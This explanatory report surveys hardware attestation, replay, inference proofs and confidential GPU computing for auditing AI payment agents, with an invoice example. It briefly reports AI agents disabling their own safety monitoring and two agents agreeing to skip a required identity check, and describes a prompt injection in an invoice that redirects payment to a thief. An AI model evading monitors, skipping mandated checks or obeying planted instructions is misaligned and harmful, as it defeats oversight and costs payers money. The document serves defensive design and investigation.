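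A follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026), addressed one of these limits by replacing the home-made verifier with Veraison, an open-source community project maintained by several organisations. Veraison accepted the good quote and rejected both a swapped outcome and a quote with one altered byte. It also accepted a replayed quote, because its code for this type of TPM evidence never compared the nonces. Sokolov reported the gap and demonstrated a fix, part of which the project's developers have since adopted.

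The follow-up put the outcome's hash in register 4 instead of the caller's data field, and gave Veraison the expected register value in advance. This works for a demonstration with one known outcome, but a company paying invoices would need a new reference value for every payment, so the original arrangement looks more practical. The experiment still used an emulated TPM. Sokolov planned to run it on a real chip at an IETF event in Vienna in July 2026, but the August paper lists that as future work.

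### Measuring a real model

To replace the stand-in value in register 3, the operator would have to hash the model's actual weights before loading them. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, so a server that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need 32 seconds. That delay is acceptable at start-up but not before every payment. Sokolov points to Linux's existing system for measuring files as a way to hash the weights.

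The operator should measure the list of the agent's permitted tools as well as the weights, settings and standing instructions. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, suggest fixing an agent's tools at the start of a session and including them in the measurement. A bank could then tell that nobody had added a tool since. Kurtz and Krawiecka present this as speculative, and warn that tools that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer files and send email can leak those files.

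A measurement taken from disk also doesn't cover what happens after the software copies the weights to a graphics processor. Many companies have more basic work to do first. Kurtz and Krawiecka put hardware attestation in the later phases of their plan for businesses because it has little value for an unregistered agent with no assigned owner.

### Three versions of the £48,000 payment

Sokolov gives each action two separate verdicts. The first uses the action record and the company's rules to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is too incomplete to tell, indeterminate. The second uses the quote to classify the machine as attested, contested or expired.

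Suppose the company requires its finance manager to approve any payment over £1,000, using a key that only the manager holds. The approval names the payee's account and the amount. The bank issues a nonce for each payment and keeps the quote. A £48,000 payment could then produce any of these results:

| | Manager's approval | Register 3 | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal payment | £48,000 to the supplier | Matches the audited model | Authorised, attested |
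| Swapped model | £48,000 to the supplier | Does not match | Authorised, contested |
| Misread amount | £4,800 to the supplier | Matches the audited model | Unauthorised, attested |

In the normal payment, the manager signs for £48,000, the agent sends £48,000 and the machine is in its approved state. If the supplier says the money has not arrived, the investigator has good reason to look first at the bank or at the account details the manager approved.

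In the swapped-model case, an administrator has replaced the audited model with a smaller one to save money. The action record looks the same as in the normal payment, so nobody would notice the swap without the quote. The payment may still be legitimate, since the manager's signature does not depend on the agent's machine and the bank can confirm where the money went. But the investigator can no longer rely on anything that only the agent's software reported, such as whether the invoice matched a purchase order. The company has also broken its promise to the regulator, even if no money went missing.

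In the misread-amount case, the invoice is for £4,800 and the manager approves that sum, but the agent reads an extra zero and sends £48,000. The hardware evidence is flawless, so a company that relied on attestation alone would find nothing wrong. The fault is in the payment process, which let the agent send an amount that did not match the approval.

### Why re-running the model is a poor check

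An investigator can rarely establish what the model did by giving it the same invoice again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can therefore produce different text, and sometimes different actions, even if nobody tampered with either.

For an exact re-run, the operator would have to record or preserve:

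- the model's weights and the complete input, including the agent's standing instructions and every document it read;
- the sampling settings;
- the state of the random-number generator when the model began its answer;
- the exact numerical software and hardware, and how the system scheduled the calculation.

The operator can record only the generator's seed (its starting number) if the software resets the generator for each answer and always uses the same algorithm. Sokolov would measure the sampling settings and the generator's state into the TPM along with the model, so the operator could not choose convenient values afterwards.

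The numerical details matter because computers round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition can vary. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that results also change with the shape of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

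Checks that allow for small numerical differences avoid some of this trouble. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes one called TOPLOC, which stores 258 bytes of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A verifier runs the model once over the same text and looks for an approximate match. This requires the full text and the model's weights, and customers of a commercial model have no access to the weights.

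For a payment, an investigator can more easily check whether the model usually pays this account when given this invoice. If it does so in 97 of 100 re-runs, the record is believable even though the wording differs each time. If it never does, something else probably affected the original decision. This evidence is only statistical, but it is often the best available without an exact re-run.

### Proof of Execution

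Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, pay less attention to the machine and more to controlling each action. Their system describes a run of an agent with three objects: a contract that sets out what the agent may do, a signed trace of events, and a "replay context" that holds what someone would need to reconstruct the run. In the invoice case it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment of £48,000.
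2. A gateway, which is a separate program, compares the proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
3. If the gateway allows the payment, a component called the effector prepares to send it. Only the effector has the bank password.
4. The effector must report the payment to a recorder and receive a signed acknowledgement before it sends anything.

The gateway can therefore stop the misread-amount payment, provided the contract ties each payment to the manager's approval. It is also harder to leave a payment out of the record than with a VeritasChain log, because the effector cannot pay without first creating a record. However, a staff member with a copy of the bank password can pay without leaving a trace in the system.

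Rhodes and Kang measured an average added delay of about 2.7 milliseconds over 1,000 trials. This raised the time for a single action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and for a batch of 50 parallel actions from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the seconds a language model needs to read an invoice. Their validator also rejected every trace in which they had bypassed the gateway or altered an event, in 10,000 trials of each. They say this confirms that the mechanism works but does not establish its security, since an attacker who could forge the gateway's signature would pass validation.

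Replay uses captured material instead of contacting the outside world again. If the agent looked up a supplier's bank details in March, the replay supplies the answer the agent got then. The context also includes the model's hash and the random seeds. Rhodes and Kang assume that the same inputs always lead to the same next step, but this will not hold for a model on a graphics processor unless the operator also fixes the numerical details.

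They also assume that nobody has tampered with the gateway or recorder. A TPM quote would help here, because a company that runs both could tamper with them. The gateway may be a better thing to attest than the model. Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that attestation can give assurance about a program's behaviour if the program is fixed and deterministic, as a simple gateway can be, but not if it is a reasoning agent. They cite an experiment in which two agents agreed to skip a required identity check, apparently because the models treated the rule as negotiable. A gateway outside the model would have enforced the check.

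### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A TPM quote requires trust in the company that made the chip, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics. The model's provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider generates a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a defence against a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

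Proofs are still expensive, although costs have fallen. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic's system FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long as ordinary inference. The most recent figures compare as follows, though each system uses a somewhat different baseline:

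| System | Model | Time to prove, compared with running the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 71–93 times the time to read the input | Song |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | About 103 times | Song |

Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. If the agent called its model 20 times to handle the invoice, with 4,096 tokens in each call, the proofs would cost $1.28 and take about 31 minutes. That cost is small for a £48,000 payment, and a supplier can wait half an hour, but the proofs would be too slow for a card purchase.

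The systems have other restrictions that probably matter more than the price. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Sable also requires the company to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This avoids the rounding problem, but that version's most likely next token matches the ordinary version's only 86.3% of the time. FlashProve hides the weights, but it does not check random sampling, and by default each proof covers a single token.

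FlashProve-Next works with the model as the provider runs it, but checks only random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half the computation wrong and still pass. Song suggests proving about 1% of responses to keep the total cost manageable. That might deter a provider from routinely substituting a cheaper model, but it would leave most payments without a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI* also tests a sampled check, which takes milliseconds but gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

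A proof of inference also doesn't cover everything an agent does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier systems prove only the model's computation, so a dishonest provider could invent the result of a tool call and feed it to the model. In the invoice case, someone could show the model a false purchase order and then correctly prove that the right model had approved the invoice. The proof also wouldn't cover the manager's authority to pay.

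A company that controls its own server can show which model was running much more cheaply with attestation than with a proof. A proof makes more sense when a customer distrusts the operator's hardware or needs evidence that anyone can check years later.

### When approved software follows a hidden instruction

Suppose the £48,000 invoice again contains a hidden instruction to pay a thief. The agent copies the thief's account number into its approval request, and the manager signs without checking it against the supplier's old details. The verdicts are "authorised" and "attested", the same as for the normal payment, and neither verdict shows why the model chose that account.

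Proof of Execution would stop the payment if the contract listed the supplier's permitted accounts. If the contract let the manager approve a new account, the payment would go through. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that their system does not prevent prompt injection.

To find the cause, an investigator would need the email itself. A hash of the email in the action record would help confirm that a saved copy is the original, but nobody can recover hidden text from a hash. Finding the text would show that an attack took place, but not that it worked, since the agent might have taken the wrong account number from somewhere else. To test this, the investigator could run the same model many times on the invoice with the hidden text and many times without it. If the agent chose the thief's account in most of the runs with the text and in none of the others, the text very probably caused the payment.

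## Attesting the GPU: Nvidia's confidential computing

The graphics processor (GPU) that does most of a model's arithmetic has its own memory, firmware and control processors, which the server's TPM ordinarily doesn't measure. On a standard server, an administrator can read and change the GPU's memory from the host. In the invoice case, someone with that access could alter the agent's model in GPU memory after the operating system had hashed the model file, and the TPM quote would still match.

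Nvidia introduced a confidential-computing mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the Blackwell generation (including the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000). In this mode the GPU blocks the host from accessing most of its memory, encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU and can sign a report on its state. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, so the server also needs an Intel or AMD processor with a suitable TEE.

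### From a fused key to a signed report

Nvidia has published only an outline of how the mode works internally. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together a fuller account by intercepting traffic on an H100 server and comparing it with Nvidia's driver code and patents. The evidence builds up as follows:

1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it, which leads back to Nvidia's root certificate.
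2. When the power comes on, the GPU's control processors start in sequence. The GPU runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.
3. The GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The Nvidia driver in the confidential virtual machine agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from it to protect their traffic.
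5. A verifier program in the same virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. It also checks the certificates and asks an Nvidia online service whether any of them has been revoked.
6. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report is the GPU's equivalent of a TPM quote and contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready.

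Programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The second step is also stricter than a TPM's measured boot. A TPM records whatever firmware starts, including an attacker's, whereas the GPU won't start firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed.

A bank outside the server can't rely on the verifier's answer until it has checked the virtual machine, because a doctored one could falsely report that the GPU had passed. The bank therefore needs the CPU's quote as well as the GPU's report. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026) describes the company's remote service, which checks both together. A bank that uses this service depends on Nvidia to vouch for the chip, supply the GPU's reference values and issue the verdict. Nvidia has less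 reason than the agent's operator to lie about a disputed payment, but one mistake or stolen key at Nvidia could affect every bank that relies on the service.

The connection between CPU and GPU can also have flaws even when the attestation report is good. Gu and colleagues found that the host could see unencrypted details of the driver's commands to the GPU, such as their position in a queue. An attacker might reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing those details, but couldn't rewrite the commands' contents. The software that moves a customer's own data to the GPU is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues couldn't tell whether it has similar problems. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

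### What the GPU's report leaves out

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, including whether confidential mode is on. The GPU treats a model's weights as data, so the report would look the same whether the invoice agent ran the audited model or a cheaper one. Other measurements have to fill in the rest:

| Item | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| GPU firmware and settings | The GPU's signed report |
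| The virtual machine's firmware, operating system and starting software | The CPU's quote |
| The agent's program | The CPU's quote if the program is part of the starting image, otherwise a separate measurement |
| Model weights, standing instructions and list of tools | The same |
| The invoice, the manager's approval and the payment | Signed action records |

In *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes (software for running programs across many servers), the measurement in the CPU's quote includes the operating system and the deployed workload. But the processor calculates this measurement before the operating system starts, so it doesn't cover anything added later. If the agent downloads its weights after start-up, the operator has to hash them separately.

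An administrator may also be able to get inside a virtual machine after it has passed every check. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line in a running confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. EnclaveX therefore measures the application too, and gives it decryption keys only if that measurement matches a policy. It also disables the operating system's functions for copying out a program's memory.

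On a server with an H200, attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the test application, which did nothing except exit, added about 15 milliseconds. Schambach and colleagues had to skip one check of Intel's signature because their processor was a pre-production model. They also had to skip any GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise. A complete check over a real network would probably take longer. The delay hardly matters at start-up, and an invoice agent could even run the check before each payment, but it would be far too slow before each trade.

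### How Blackwell differs from Hopper

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Access controls keep the host out; not encrypted | Access controls keep the host out; accounts of encryption conflict |
| Data between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through shared buffers | The same, with a direct encrypted route planned |
| Data between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
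| Use of several GPUs | One virtual machine gets all eight | One virtual machine can have up to eight; a B300 server can also split them among customers |

The difference between Hopper's and Blackwell's NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, matters for large models, which often need several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted and gives the whole eight-GPU server to one customer. This keeps other customers from listening in, but someone with equipment inside the server might still be able to. Blackwell encrypts NVLink.

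Sources disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, report that the H100 does not and its successor, the B100, does, but they tested only the H100. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured B300 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs and describe the memory as protected by access controls instead of encryption. The white paper lists NVLink encryption as a feature of Blackwell's multi-GPU mode but doesn't say that memory is encrypted, apart from a passing reference to keys for "GPU memories". A bank should probably assume that the memory is unencrypted until Nvidia documents otherwise. Nvidia's protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks on both generations.

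The direct encrypted route between CPU and GPU would remove the shared buffers, which cause much of the slowdown described below. It needs support from the CPU, GPU, firmware and driver. According to Gu and colleagues, release 590 of Nvidia's driver still used only the shared buffers on both generations.

### The unattested links on a shared B300 server

A B300 server has eight GPUs, and its owner can divide them among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Switches carry data between the GPUs. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets the switches' routing tables, which determine where each GPU's traffic can go.

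Yin and Wang reported in a May 2026 paper that a customer cannot yet attest this part of the system. A customer with a confidential virtual machine can check the CPU's quote, the GPUs' reports and the state of the links as seen from inside the virtual machine. But this evidence doesn't cover the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables, so the customer has to trust the host for all three.

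Suppose a bank runs its agent on two of the eight GPUs and another company rents two more. The bank can prove that its own GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode, but not that the switches keep the two customers' traffic apart. NVLink encryption should prevent the other company from reading misrouted data. Yin and Wang did not demonstrate an attack, and when they ran two such customers side by side, each saw only its own GPUs. But the bank would still have to trust the server owner to keep the traffic separate, and attestation is supposed to remove the need for that trust.

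Nvidia says attestation in Hopper's multi-GPU mode covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs, so that mode doesn't have the same gap. On a B300 server, a bank can avoid the problem by using a single GPU, which has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 64-gigabyte model in the earlier example. Renting all eight GPUs would keep other tenants off the server but leave the host in control of the switches.

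Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that customers can attest, and signing the routing tables. A fix will become more important as these systems grow. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across an entire rack with the next generation, Rubin.

### Measured costs

Estimates of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than half. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, show how much depends on software, by running models on the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. The table compares their results with others:

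| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters; various batch and input sizes | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion; 128 tokens in and out, batches of 1–64 | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion; standard software, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
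| One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion; modified software, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion; generating text under heavy load | 13–26% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | GPT-OSS, 120 billion; about 1.2 requests a second | 1% | Yin and Wang |
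| B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion; 4–256 requests at once | 1–7.5% | Nvidia |

The H100 and H200 belong to the same generation, yet their results differ by a factor of about eight. Schambach and colleagues used short inputs and different serving software, and either could account for much of the difference. A bank should therefore test its own model and software before it budgets for confidential mode.

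Companies that sell confidential computing produced all the Blackwell figures. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own table shows a loss of 2% or less in only two of the fourteen settings, and an average loss of 3.9%.

### Why moving data costs more than computing

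Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, because the data was already in the GPU's protected memory. The delays occur when data moves between the CPU and GPU.

The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. To send it an invoice, the driver has to encrypt the text and copy it into a shared buffer. The GPU then fetches the text and decrypts it. The answer comes back the same way. On the B300, this process cut one program's transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. At those speeds, a 64-gigabyte model would take about 5.7 seconds to load instead of 1.2.

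Confidential computing slows small transfers more than large ones because each transfer has a fixed overhead, regardless of size. In one test, it raised the time to copy a small item into an existing buffer from 25 microseconds to 31. When the software had to set up a new buffer first, the average rose from 32 microseconds to 1,389.

Confidential computing also adds a fixed delay to each command sent to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command on a B200, compared with 3.5 without it. A language model produces text one token at a time, and in their test each step needed about 185 commands. The extra 12 microseconds per command added a little over 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

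Serving software also usually saves time by copying one token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the wait to a separate thread, which cut the performance loss on one GPU from more than a third to under 1%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost performance on a B300 by changing a single setting.

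When a system uses several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that software can't remove. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced bandwidth by 10–18% and raised the delay for a small message between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

### Batch scoring and fast trading

A bank that scores loan applications overnight can load the model once and process applications in large batches, which spreads the fixed overhead across many of them. If the job normally takes eight hours, a 3% loss of throughput adds about 15 minutes.

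The loss could be greater if each application is long and the answer is short. When several GPUs share a model, reading the input requires a burst of encrypted traffic between them, which takes up a larger share of the running time when the answer is short. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048, with 1,024 tokens of input on eight B200s. A 14.4% loss would add about 80 minutes to the overnight job. A model that fits on one GPU avoids this traffic.

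For a small model, the bank may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 entirely inside CPU-based TEEs and lost less than 10% of throughput on a single processor. At small batch sizes, renting a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as using the CPU.

High-frequency trading is a much worse fit because the algorithm has to respond to each price change as it arrives and can't wait to fill a batch. If each decision took ten separate GPU commands, confidential mode would add about 120 microseconds on a B200, not counting the time to copy data to and from the GPU. Bundling the commands into one would cut that to about 12 microseconds, which is still a long time for firms that compete over microseconds. These are rough estimates, since none of the benchmarks included a trading model. The delay would hardly matter for an AI agent that spends several seconds reading a company's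 results before it trades.

### EQTY Lab's recording and policy checks

EQTY Lab, which sells AI governance software, offers two products meant to record an AI system's actions and stop those that break the rules. EQTY Lab (2024) announced one of them, Verifiable Compute, with Intel and Nvidia in December. It runs in Intel's confidential virtual machines and on H100 and H200 GPUs. A "notary" records the data and code that an AI system uses and issues certificates that anyone can check in a web browser. If the system fails a mandatory check, a "governance gate" halts it.

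EQTY Lab (2026) announced Verifiable Runtime in March 2026, which moves the checks to an Nvidia BlueField data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a card with its own processors and memory that normally handles a server's network traffic. In EQTY Lab's design, the DPU monitors the agent, applies the company's policies and signs records with keys that the agent's software can't reach. The monitor is kept separate because an agent may interfere with one it can reach. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

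The DPU could serve as the gateway in Proof of Execution and stop the invoice agent's payment with the misread amount, provided the agent had no other route to the bank. Because the check would run on separate hardware, the agent could not switch it off even if a hidden instruction took over the agent completely.

EQTY Lab's announcements contain no test results, so these benefits remain company claims:

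| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The record is "tamperproof" | No published test; a signed record normally makes changes detectable, not impossible |
| An agent cannot compromise the DPU through software | Plausible, since the DPU is separate hardware, but no published attack test |
| The checks run at "near-zero cost" | No measurements; confidential mode on the GPU has its own cost |
| The system proves "behavior alignment" | No published method for testing this; a signature can show which policy ran, but not that the policy catches every harmful action |

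The announcement also does not explain how the DPU would inspect an agent inside a confidential virtual machine. EQTY Lab says the DPU can inspect the agent by reading the server's memory directly, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a confidential virtual machine blocks such access by default. The DPU would need special permission, or the agent's software would have to send it the relevant data. If the software chose what to send, a compromised agent could leave things out, although the DPU could still inspect any payment instruction that it was able to read on its way to the bank.

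Although the DPU is separate from the agent, the company that runs the agent would normally own the DPU and write its policies. A bank would therefore want an attestation of the DPU's software and a copy of the policies. EQTY Lab says the DPU can sign hashes of code, which might provide the attestation. EQTY Lab lists finance among its markets, but neither announcement names a bank that uses the products.

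## Releasing data and signing keys only to attested software: Swift's trials and AI agents' wallets

An operator can enforce attestation automatically by encrypting whatever the software needs, such as customer records or a payment key, and having a separate service control decryption. The service checks the machine's quote and releases the secret only if the measurements match its policy. Software that fails the check can still run, but it can't read the records or sign payments.

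### How a key service checks a quote

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, documents this process in detail. Its Nitro Enclaves are TEEs that run beside an ordinary rented server, and its Key Management Service (KMS) holds keys and decrypts data for callers with permission. Suppose a bank wants an AI model in an enclave to read customer records, without letting the staff who run the server read them:

1. The bank creates a master key in KMS. It then asks KMS for a data key and receives two copies, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
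2. The bank encrypts the records with the readable copy, deletes that copy, and stores the encrypted records with the encrypted data key.
3. The bank writes a policy that lets KMS decrypt the data key only for an enclave with certain measurements.
4. The enclave starts and obtains an attestation document, which is Nitro's form of quote. The document contains the enclave's measurements and a public key whose private half stays in the enclave.
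5. The enclave sends KMS the encrypted data key and the document. KMS checks that a genuine enclave produced the document and compares the measurements with the policy.
6. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.

The server passes these messages along but can't read the data key. A thief who copied the attestation document and sent it to KMS couldn't read the reply, because only the enclave can decrypt it. Customers can also monitor attested requests in AWS's activity logs, so an auditor can see when an enclave requested a key.

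The bank must decide how strict its policy should be. If the policy specifies the exact measurement of the enclave's software, the bank has to change it with every update. The policy can instead specify the certificate used to sign the software. Anjuna, a confidential-computing company, lists this certificate among the available measurements. Updates then work without a policy change, but anyone who can sign software with that certificate can get the records. An old version with a known flaw would also pass unless the bank added a check to exclude it.

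The control depends on how tightly the bank controls the policy itself. If a customer doesn't write a policy, AWS creates a default one that gives the account that owns the key full access to it. The attestation condition must also apply to every rule that permits decryption. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for security mistakes, rates a missing condition as a high-severity fault, because an intruder on the server could then use the key without the enclave.

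In the invoice case, a company that put its agent's payment key under such a policy would protect the key from intruders and most of its own staff. This would not reassure the company's bank, because the company's administrators could rewrite the policy. The bank would have to own the master key to get that assurance. The company and the bank would both still depend on AWS, which supplies the enclave, signs and checks the attestation document, and holds the master key.

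KMS also has no control over a secret after releasing it. The policy can't stop approved software from copying customer records into an unprotected file. Changing the policy stops future releases but doesn't remove a key already in an enclave's memory.

### Swift's design for shared fraud detection

Swift, the network that carried the fraudulent payment orders in the Bangladesh Bank theft, has tested ways for banks to detect fraud together without showing each other their customers' payments. A criminal may move stolen money through five banks, each of which sees only one ordinary transfer. Privacy law and commercial secrecy often prevent the banks from combining their records.

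*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes Swift's design for federated learning, which trains a shared model while each bank's records stay at the bank. Swift sends each bank a copy of its model for spotting unusual payments. Each bank trains its copy on its own records and returns only the resulting changes to the model. A central server managed by Swift averages the changes and sends the improved model back.

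Suppose that training on 6 million payments at Bank A raises one of the model's weights by 0.02, and training on 4 million at Bank B lowers the same weight by 0.01. The server gives each bank influence in proportion to its number of payments:

(6 × 0.02 − 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.008

The shared model's weight therefore rises by 0.008. A real model has far more weights, and the changes to them can reveal something about the payments a bank trained on, particularly if it trained on only a few unusual ones.

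Google's design therefore includes secure aggregation, which lets the server calculate the total without learning what each bank contributed. In one common method, Banks A and B agree on a secret random number, say 5. A adds it to its figure of 0.12 and B subtracts it from its figure of −0.04, so the server receives 5.12 and −5.04. Neither number alone reveals a bank's figure, but they add up to the correct total of 0.08. If only two banks take part, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. With 13 banks, 12 would have to collude to work out the last bank's figure.

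The design also runs the central server in a TEE, which should prevent whoever hosts the machine from reading the banks' updates or changing how the server combines them. But this reassures a bank only if someone it trusts has checked the server's quote against code the bank has reviewed. Dave and Santhanagopalan don't explain who would do this. If Swift did all the checking, the banks would be relying on Swift's word. It would be better for each bank to encrypt its update and release the key only to a server with the approved measurements, as in the AWS example.

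It is also unclear how far the protection extends to the banks' own machines. Dave and Santhanagopalan say the banks' data stays encrypted even during computation, which would require a TEE or special encryption at every bank. But their list of components puts only the central server in a TEE. If the banks' machines provide no quotes, an intruder at one bank could send updates that train the shared model to miss certain frauds. Secure aggregation would make the compromised bank harder to identify because it hides each bank's updates.

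### What the 2025 trials measured

Swift (2025) announced results in September 2025 from experiments with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. The institutions tested two uses of what Swift calls privacy-enhancing technologies. In one, they checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In the other, they used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions, and it was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

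The doubling therefore came from the federated-learning experiment, not the account checks. Swift's announcement doesn't mention TEEs, so it isn't evidence that the server in Google's design worked as planned. A TEE would have had little effect on the detection figure, since it protects a calculation without changing the answer. Detection most likely improved because the model learned from more banks' data. A model trained on the same records pooled together might have done as well or better.

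"Twice as effective" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Catching 10% of frauds instead of 5% would be much less useful than catching 80% instead of 40%. Swift's announcement doesn't give the number of false alarms, which bank staff would have to investigate. Because the transactions were artificial, the result depends on how closely the invented frauds resembled real ones.

Swift said it intended to run a second phase with real transactions, but no results from one appear to be public. In April 2026 Rhino Federated Computing, which supplies the federated-learning platform, was still describing its work with Swift as a proof of concept, according to FinTech Global's *Inside Rhino’s push to make privacy-preserving AML collaboration work*. But Swift uses AI on live payments in its Payment Controls Service, which lets banks flag or block suspicious transfers. Swift's *Harnessing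 AI in the fight against payments fraud* (2024) describes the separate pilot that led to this use, in which the model learned from past traffic on Swift's own network.

Rhino's chief executive, Ittai Dayan, told FinTech Global that the company uses TEEs when it combines the banks' updates, but that trust and governance had been harder problems than the technology. Compliance officers first wanted to know how they could be sure that their data never left the bank. Attestation can help by showing which code received a bank's update, but the banks still have to agree on who is liable for the shared model's mistakes. Five banks in Singapore have taken a more direct approach and begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026).

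### tee_hee_he and its developers' access

In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, used a TEE to lock themselves out of their AI agent. The agent, tee_hee_he, posted on the social network X every 30 minutes and had a wallet for ether, Ethereum's currency. Whoever has a wallet's private key can spend the money in it. The developers wanted to prove that no human had the agent's key or was writing its posts.

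The wallet was simple, because the program in the TEE could generate the private key itself and never send it out. The X account took more work, since the developers already knew its password. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the program took over:

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program confirmed that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated.
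2. The program logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email account. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. The program then obtained a quote that included the name of the X account. The published code requested this quote only after the takeover, so the quote was evidence that the takeover had happened.

Anyone could in principle build the published code and compare its measurement with the quote, although several links in the announcement still read "TODO". The virtual machine had no remote login, so the developers could turn it off but could not access it. Unless someone had forged the quote by tampering with the hardware, an outsider who made the comparison could be fairly confident that the developers no longer knew the password.

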